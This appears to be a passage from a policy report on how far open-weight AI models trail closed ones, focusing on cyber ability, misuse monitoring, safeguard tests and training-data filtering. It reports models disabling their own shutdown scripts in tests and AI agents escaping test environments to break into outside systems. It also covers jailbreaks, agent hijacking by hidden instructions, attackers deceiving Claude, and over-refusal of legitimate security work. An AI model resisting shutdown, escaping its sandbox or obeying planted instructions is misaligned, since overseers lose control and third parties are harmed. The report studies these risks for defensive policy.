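lag at release = date the weights became public − date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions, so scores from different years are not comparable. Raschka instead used the company's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

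| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| First closed model to reach that score | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Weights became public | 4 November | 1 December |
| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |

The lag of the best open-weight model grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better one. K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days between 4 November and 3 December because its score stayed the same while the model it matched got 29 days older. If a new leader appeared every 90 days, always 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 days to 154 before each new release, and would average 109. Lag at release therefore understates how far behind people who use open-weight models usually are.

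For a government, however, the lag at release matters more, because it measures the time from when an ability first appeared in a public closed model to when anyone could download a model that had it. Raschka calculates that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. These figures show no steady trend.

Neither version of the lag predicts when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on 3 December, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, and no open-weight model had yet reached that level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar point about GLM-5.2. In June that model matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of both.

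The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 24 October, 53 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and published the weights 11 days later. The hosted release date is more useful for comparing the companies' technical progress, while the date the weights were published is more relevant to control.

### Other estimates

#### General ability

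In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes its central estimate for GPT-5.5.

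In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points, which it compared to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the 2026 edition of the index, those two models are less than 3 points apart. Epoch AI had evidently revised the scores, so the change from three months to four is only weak evidence that open-weight models were falling behind.

Mozilla's estimate is 4.4 months. It used data from METR, an American research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to this ratio:

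2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have one of about 7 hours.

In the same fit, the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which is a reason to doubt that the rates will last. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. It has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open-source software, though its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

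#### Cyber ability

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at skills useful for cyberattacks, testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. A person with a technical background could solve the easiest, while the hardest were for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

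For the second test, AISI built simulated computer networks that a model had to attack without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Breaking into it fully takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not a leading cyber model even then. AISI gives this result less weight because it used only a few networks. It is also unclear whether the models stopped because they lacked the skill for a particular step or could not keep a long plan going.

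AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Later tests suggest that the lag did not keep shrinking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes also gave the models 41 known faults in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading models turned an average of 20 faults into attacks that ran the attacker's own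 code, the most serious outcome, while K3 turned none. By Raschka's general index, however, K3 was only 95 days behind.

In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training, so the model's 64-day lag is probably a poor guide to how far behind it is in cyber ability.

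| Estimate | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 and 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The leading models since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | A trend fitted to several models | METR's tasks for agents | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
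| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

#### The choice of benchmark

The measured lag of open-weight models can depend heavily on the choice of tests. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) plotted the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Extending the line gave a lag of zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks from the same company had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

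At the start of September, Mozilla found the best open-weight model 3 points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index. By late November, K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Fable 5.2. Anthropic had released a better model in between, but Artificial Analysis had also revised the index's tests, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did somewhat worse on the new tests.

The gap also varies widely between tasks, which a single score doesn't show. Mozilla collected results, mostly from the developers themselves, in which Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work and OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. On professional tasks such as writing reports, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means that graders comparing the two would be expected to prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek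 V4-Pro scored 41%.

#### Training aimed at the tests

Developers can train on problems that resemble well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not. This makes a model look closer to the frontier than it is on unusual tasks. Closed developers do it too, but a developer that is behind and needs its new release to attract attention has a stronger reason to.

Less familiar tests tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind, compared with four months on the general index. Barry's cybersecurity result is similar. These differences do not prove that developers trained their models for the more familiar tests, because they may have invested less in images and cybersecurity.

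Developers' own comparisons need the most caution. Amazon's Ergo scored higher than K3.1 Pro on the company's internal software engineering test, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. But on DeepSWE, a public test, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% to Ergo's 74.2%, according to Amazon's figures.

#### Closed models that nobody outside can use

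All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to outsiders. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months would mean a technical lead of seven months. The estimates therefore make followers look closer than they are. The extra months before release do not give outside defenders more time, because they cannot prepare with a model they do not know about.

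### Does each period need its own test?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published in the chip and AI newsletter *SemiAnalysis*, objects to tracking the lag with one set of tests over many years. It argues that every benchmark is designed to separate the models of its time, and stops being informative once developers have improved their models enough that nearly all of them score highly.

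They divide the history into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. For the first period, they compared Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice questions. They ran most of the tests themselves, using software and hardware from the time to serve the open-weight models. In their account, a leading laboratory pulls ahead at the start of each period with a new method, then others work out the method and catch up. They found that with each new period, open-weight models took half as long to match the period's first closed model.

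This fits the longer history, in which the public waited about two years for the weights of a model the size of GPT-3 but only 130 days for one that matched OpenAI's first reasoning model. However, three periods allow only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by taste. Followers could also match the first model of each period, such as the first reasoning model or the first good agent, faster each time and still stay four months behind the best current model, if closed developers were improving faster too. Cloutier and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's fairly stable figures.

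Their argument does show a weakness in using a single average. A steady four-month lag could come from followers who are level on older skills and a year behind on the newest. Abilities that first appear at the frontier are often the ones a government most wants to know about, and general indexes are slow to include them.

### How widely people use these models

Open-weight models had many users by 2026. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They report that Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. This comparison favours Fireworks because its figure is five months more recent and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT.

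More detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. The Hindustan Times reported in July that OpenRouter's customers had used the leading Chinese and American developers' models about equally in May. In June their use of the American models rose by two-thirds and their use of the Chinese ones tripled, which would make Chinese use about 1.8 times as high as American use. In August, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies had made seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more than most about price. The figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

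Open-weight models are attractive partly because they are cheaper. In tests by Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek's most capable system cost an average of $0.04 per task, Kimi K3 $0.95 and Claude Fable $2.75. Open-weight models also appeal to companies because no single supplier can withdraw them. Many companies tried them after customers around the world lost access to Fable for three weeks in the summer of 2026 because the US government had tried to limit it to American citizens.

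In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Developers put open models into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Their most common complaints were about the cost of computing (27%) and about security, privacy or legal compliance (26%), while 17% said the models were not good enough. So for many purposes, a lag of several months no longer decides which model people choose.

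### The time this leaves for preparation

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. When a closed model shows a new ability to attack computer systems, defenders with access to it can find and repair weaknesses before an open-weight model can find them. They have four to seven months, according to the cyber estimates. A cautious government would plan for less, because those estimates are averages and some models catch up faster. K3.1 Pro took only 64 days to match Fable 5.1 on general ability.

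Defenders lose part of that time if they cannot use the closed model. Fable was unavailable for three weeks, an eighth of the 175 days before Ergo matched it. Fixes also take time to reach users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could learn from each fix where the fault was.

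Once an ability is in an open-weight model, it may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models got less far. At low prices, an attacker can try repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts. If each new attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Real networks are harder because they have people and software watching for intruders, which AISI's simulation lacks.

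Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that criminals can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

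Governments have far less time to examine the open-weight model itself. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. For K3.1 Pro, the interval between the online release and the weights was again 11 days. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test but not for repairing the systems that the model could attack, so repairs have to begin when the closed model appears.

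Tom's Hardware suggests that chip controls and stronger defences against distillation could increase the Chinese developers' lag to about nine months. Whether a longer lag would add preparation time would depend on everyone who publishes weights, including developers outside China. Amazon designs its own AI chips, and American export controls do not limit its computing power in the United States. If the Chinese companies had published nothing in the second half of 2026, anyone could still have downloaded a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 less than six months after Fable 5's release.

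## Watching use and correcting faults once weights are public

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company investigated and responded, which it could do because every request passed through its own service.

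The attackers had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to common tools for testing network security. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking a stolen password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

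This deception worked until Anthropic detected the sustained activity. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. Closing the accounts could not recover stolen data, and the group had apparently already handed some of its access to other teams.

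### The same attack with downloaded weights

If the group had run an equally capable open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer would have received no requests to investigate. Most of the remaining evidence would have been on the victims' networks: scans, logins with stolen passwords, new user accounts and large transfers of data. The speed of the attack might have suggested automation, but the group relied mainly on widely available tools, so investigators could easily have missed that a language model was involved.

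Anthropic could also link the victims, because the same accounts had attacked them. Each victim alone would have seen only one intrusion, and some might have missed it.

| | Attackers use hosted Claude | Attackers run downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the requests | Anthropic's logs | Files on the attackers' machines, if police seize them |
| Link between victims | Accounts that attacked several targets | Shared servers or methods, if investigators compare cases |
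| Warning to victims | Anthropic can contact the targets it finds in its logs | Victims depend on their own defences or a security firm |
| Stopping the attack | Anthropic closes the accounts | Victims block the intruders, or a cloud company or the police shut down their servers |
| Preventing a repeat | Anthropic improves detection for all its customers | Victims repair their systems, but the attackers keep the model |

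Outside investigators can sometimes identify the model hackers used. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson do not specify whether the hackers ran the weights themselves or used a hosted service, whose operator could have closed their accounts.

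### What a developer loses on publication

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it has logs only from its own hosted service. Anthropic labelled 37 groups in its September 2026 report on misuse. DeepSeek could compile a similar list for its own customers, but not for people who run its weights on their own computers.

A provider can't use account bans to stop someone who has a copy of the weights, because that person doesn't need an account to run the model. Banned users of a closed service can try to open new accounts, but they have to get past the provider's checks each time.

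The developer also loses any filter that runs outside the model. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Some faults are easy to correct on a hosted service. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested a later model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, through DeepSeek's public API. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. A host could add that instruction to every conversation in an afternoon. With downloaded weights, each user has to hear about the problem and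 decide to add it. (Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so its normal behaviour may differ.)

A developer cannot recall weights, but people may stop using a faulty version on their own. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that users of open models tend to move quickly to the newest one. A faulty version may therefore fall out of ordinary use within months, except among people who want the fault.

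### Testing the safeguards inside the model

Without the host's filters, a model has only the protections its developer trained into the weights. In September 2025, the American testing centre CAISI made its first large comparison, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

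One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other data that an agent will read. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

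CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which used these results to promote American AI. That interest can't easily explain such a large jailbreak gap, and outsiders can repeat the DeepSeek half of the comparison. But gpt-oss also has open weights, so the comparison was more between American and Chinese developers than between open and closed models.

CAISI has since tested several newer Chinese models, with less one-sided results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 questions with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as requests for help with sabotage or evading security software. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the questions with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tested succeeded against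 it. CAISI's automated search for better attacks did succeed, but GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, though fewer than the American closed models.

GLM-5.2 was much worse at refusing harmful requests when they lacked an openly malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required turning a known fault in Chrome's JavaScript software into a working attack, with up to 300 steps for each, and it never refused. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

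The non-profit SaferAI reached a similar result in 2026. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. The GLM-5.2 result need not contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious questions, because a model can refuse an openly criminal request and still accept a technical task that a criminal would find useful.

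| Tester | Model | What it refused |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 6% of overtly malicious requests under a jailbreak |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Most of 30 malicious cyber questions, but none of 10 attack-building tasks |
| SaferAI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | None of the cyber or biology tasks |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |
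| Irregular, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | None of the offensive tasks |

Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports that Anthropic, a competitor, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with relatively simple techniques.

Refusing every such task would also hinder legitimate security work. A company checking its own software needs to know whether an attacker could exploit a fault, and Opus 4.7's refusals could hinder it as they hindered SaferAI. The comparison with American models also combines the effects of refusal training and outside filters. CAISI tested the closed models with their companies' filters switched on and the Chinese models without any. This matches what a person would get from each, but it does not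 isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

All these tests underestimate how easily somebody could misuse the weights, because the testers changed only the prompts. CAISI notes that people who host a model themselves can also edit out its refusals, a technique called abliteration. The better GLM-5.2 results are therefore good news mainly for people who use the model as Z.ai published it, such as a company worried about attackers hijacking its agents.

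### Who can run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Few people own a computer that can run the largest open-weight models at a useful speed. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is too little because the weights alone would fill ten such GPUs. In practice an operator would use two servers, which leaves about 850 gigabytes for the texts the model is working on.

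| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight 141 GB GPUs each |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | One such server |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | One such server, with room to spare |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 16 GB | One gaming GPU with 24 GB |

GLM-5.2's full file is much larger because Z.ai published it at two bytes per parameter. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 1.51 terabytes. CAISI ran a version with one byte per parameter, which seems to be what Z.ai offers customers.

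A patient user can keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower than GPU memory. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so at 4 bits per parameter the server has to read about 20 gigabytes per token. If the memory delivers 400 gigabytes per second, which is plausible for a good server, the model can generate at most 20 tokens per second. That is fast enough for one person to chat with the model but far too slow for an operation like GTG-1002's, with many agents working at once.

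Renting GPUs removes much of this obstacle. At an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour, 16 GPUs cost $64 an hour, or about $15,000 for ten days. A government or a successful criminal group could easily afford this, though most hobbyists could not. The main difficulty is the skill needed to set the system up, and public software helps with that.

Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a model running on a single high-end gaming GPU could match the best models from about a year earlier, or less. Kimi K3 matched the general ability that closed models first reached in late April 2026, so on that estimate a model on a home computer could reach the same level by about April 2027. The estimate relies on benchmark scores, and small models may take longer to catch up on the long, varied tasks that an attack on a real network requires.

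### Hosts as points of control

Until then, most people who want the largest open-weight models will use a commercial host. Many people already use commercial hosts for smaller ones. Fangcun reports that OpenRouter's customers put about 33.6 trillion tokens through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in the week after its release. OpenRouter and the hosts behind it could in principle watch for misuse of a model whose weights are public.

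How much a company can see of a model's use depends on what it sells. A host that runs the model for its customers sees their prompts and could respond to misuse as Anthropic did. A cloud company that only rents out servers knows who is paying, how many GPUs they use and for how long, but does not normally see the prompts. If GTG-1002 had rented 16 GPUs and installed Kimi K3, the cloud company would have seen what looked like an ordinary customer running a large job. It could still have checked the customer's identity and shut the servers down once a victim traced the attack to them.

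Hosts may also have commercial reasons not to monitor use closely. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one host's filters can move to another. Many customers also want privacy. CAISI asked companies to host newly released open-weight models for its national security evaluations, and MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that CAISI did not want the hosts to retain the data, which is reasonable for a tester with confidential questions. A host can screen each request as it arrives without storing it, but GTG-1002 designed its requests to look harmless individually. To recognise such a campaign, a host has to keep enough information to connect requests over hours or days.

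A rule for hosts would have to specify how long they keep records and who may read them. It would also have to cover many countries, since attackers will look for the host with the weakest checks.

A company that runs the weights on its own machines becomes the host. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and testing among the tasks the company then takes on. A bank might do this well for its own staff and agents, but attackers who run the weights themselves will not report their own misuse.

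### Security firms, repositories and incident reports

When no host sees the prompts, detecting an attack depends mostly on its targets. Security firms are well placed to help because they investigate intrusions at many organisations and can compare them. CrowdStrike's finding shows that they can sometimes also identify the model used. But they see only the intrusions they investigate, usually after the attack has begun.

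Repositories such as Hugging Face control downloads of the weights they host. A repository can remove a model, attach a warning, or require users to identify themselves before downloading. It can also ask people who upload a modified model to name the original. These measures don't affect copies people have already downloaded, which they can share by torrent, as happened with LLaMA in 2023.

Incident reports could bring together evidence scattered among victims, hosts and developers. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that since 2025 China has required organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either. Z.ai briefly kept a public list of software faults that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said it would publish future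 findings through state databases.

When attackers run downloaded weights, the developer may never hear of the attack, and the victim usually does not know which model the attackers used. Victims' reports could still be useful if they included any trace of a model, such as its name in a file the attackers left behind, and if one body collected the reports and looked for patterns.

### Tracing a modified copy

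Once an investigator has found a suspicious model, they need to work out which model it came from, because people who fix a base model need to know which other models contain the same fault. There are many candidates. By some measures, modified versions of Chinese models on public repositories outnumber those of the main American developers' models combined, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

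A program can easily identify an exact copy of a model's weights by computing a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of a file, and comparing it with the hash of the original. But any change to the file produces a different hash, so this check fails if someone stores the weights at lower precision or fine-tunes them for a few minutes.

Model fingerprinting looks for signs of origin that survive such changes. If the investigator has both sets of weights, the simplest method is to compare them directly. Think of each set as a long list of numbers and measure how closely the two lists point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If fine-tuning adds a change that is 1% of the size of the original weights and unrelated to them, the similarity is:

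1 / √(1 + 0.01²) = 0.99995

Even if the added change is 10% of the original size, the similarity is still 0.995. Two unrelated lists of n numbers have a similarity of around 1/√n by chance, which is about 0.0002 for a typical LLaMA 7B matrix with 16.8 million parameters. This difference is large enough for the comparison to settle most ordinary cases. Someone could try to defeat it by reordering the model's internal units, which scrambles the list without changing the model's answers. The investigator would then have to match up the units before comparing the lists.

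Often the investigator can only send prompts to the model, for example when a company offers it as a hosted service. A developer can prepare for this before publication by training the model to give particular odd answers to secret prompts, which together act as a fingerprint. Suppose there are 20 such prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each. The probability that it gets at least five right by luck is about 1 in 65 billion, so the fingerprint can still identify the model even if later training erases most of it. More training could erase all of it, and a filter could block the odd answers, so failing to find a fingerprint is only weak evidence that the model is unrelated.

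Neither method reliably shows whether a developer trained on another model's outputs. A model trained this way does not contain the other model's weights, and similar answers can have innocent causes, such as AI-generated text on the web. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond, and outsiders cannot settle the matter by comparing weights because the American models' weights are private.

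A fingerprint also identifies only the model's origin. It might show that a fraudster's chatbot came from Kimi K3, but not who changed it, who operates it or whether the harmful behaviour was already in Moonshot's version. Investigators also need access to the model. For an attack like GTG-1002's, carried out from private servers, they would have nothing to test until somebody seized the servers. Reuel and colleagues list mapping the AI supply chain and correcting models after deployment among the open problems in this field.

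### When closed monitoring fails

Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that hosted access did not prevent some of the worst incidents of 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health portal in June, an intrusion that Australia later made public. OpenAI did not learn of it until August. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In both cases, OpenAI kept the weights private and controlled the machines. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August, just weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, that open-weight models with strong cyber skills would make attacks more common.

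Published weights also let outsiders test a model without its developer's help, which closed developers can refuse to give. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on rented servers without using Z.ai's service. Irregular also ran its own copy (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). Z.ai could not secretly change the model during these tests, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat them on the same weights. To test the full abilities of closed models, CAISI needed versions with the external safeguards switched off, which only their developers could supply.

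Lee and colleagues describe further benefits of open weights. Researchers with access to the weights can try stronger attacks and study how a model works internally. Outsiders have used open models to find weaknesses in safeguards and develop safer methods of fine-tuning, and they have audited training data where developers publish it. This work can make closed models safer too. Some users also have good reasons to avoid monitoring. A hospital or a lawyer may not want a foreign company to store confidential prompts, and a company that can search everybody's conversations for criminals can also use that access for other purposes.

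These are strong reasons to doubt that a company's monitoring alone makes closed models safe. But the 2026 failures mostly involved agents that developers were running themselves, while GTG-1002 involved a paying customer misusing a model. Monitoring can catch one kind of failure and miss the other. Open weights do not prevent the first kind either. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

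External testing and monitoring also find different things. CAISI's tests showed that GLM-5.2 would help build an attack, but no test could show that somebody was using a copy to attack a particular company. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* acknowledges that closed models were behind some of the most disturbing incidents, and argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish weights. OpenAI took about two months to learn what its agent had done in Australia, and if the agent had been running from downloaded weights on a stranger's server, OpenAI could not have stopped it even then.

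## What developers do before they publish weights

Further training can remove the refusals from a model whose weights are public. A developer that wants to limit misuse therefore has to act before publication, while it still controls every copy. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist later changes, or train a private copy to be harmful to find out how dangerous the model could become. Moonshot removed some training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and published figures on the effect, so that model is the best case for judging such measures near the frontier.

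### Filtering the training data

Refusal training often leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes only how it responds, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge.

The most thorough public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The team pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on the full dataset and the others on a version without biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons.

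A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 8% of the pretraining documents contained at least two of these terms. In the stricter version, the team discarded all of these documents throughout training. In the milder version, a small classifier checked them during the last stage of pretraining and removed only about half, which kept more harmless biology text. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

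The team tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing randomly. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

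The team then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid some of the post-training safeguards. Filtering is therefore useful when a company adapts a model for its own purposes, which can weaken post-training safeguards by accident.

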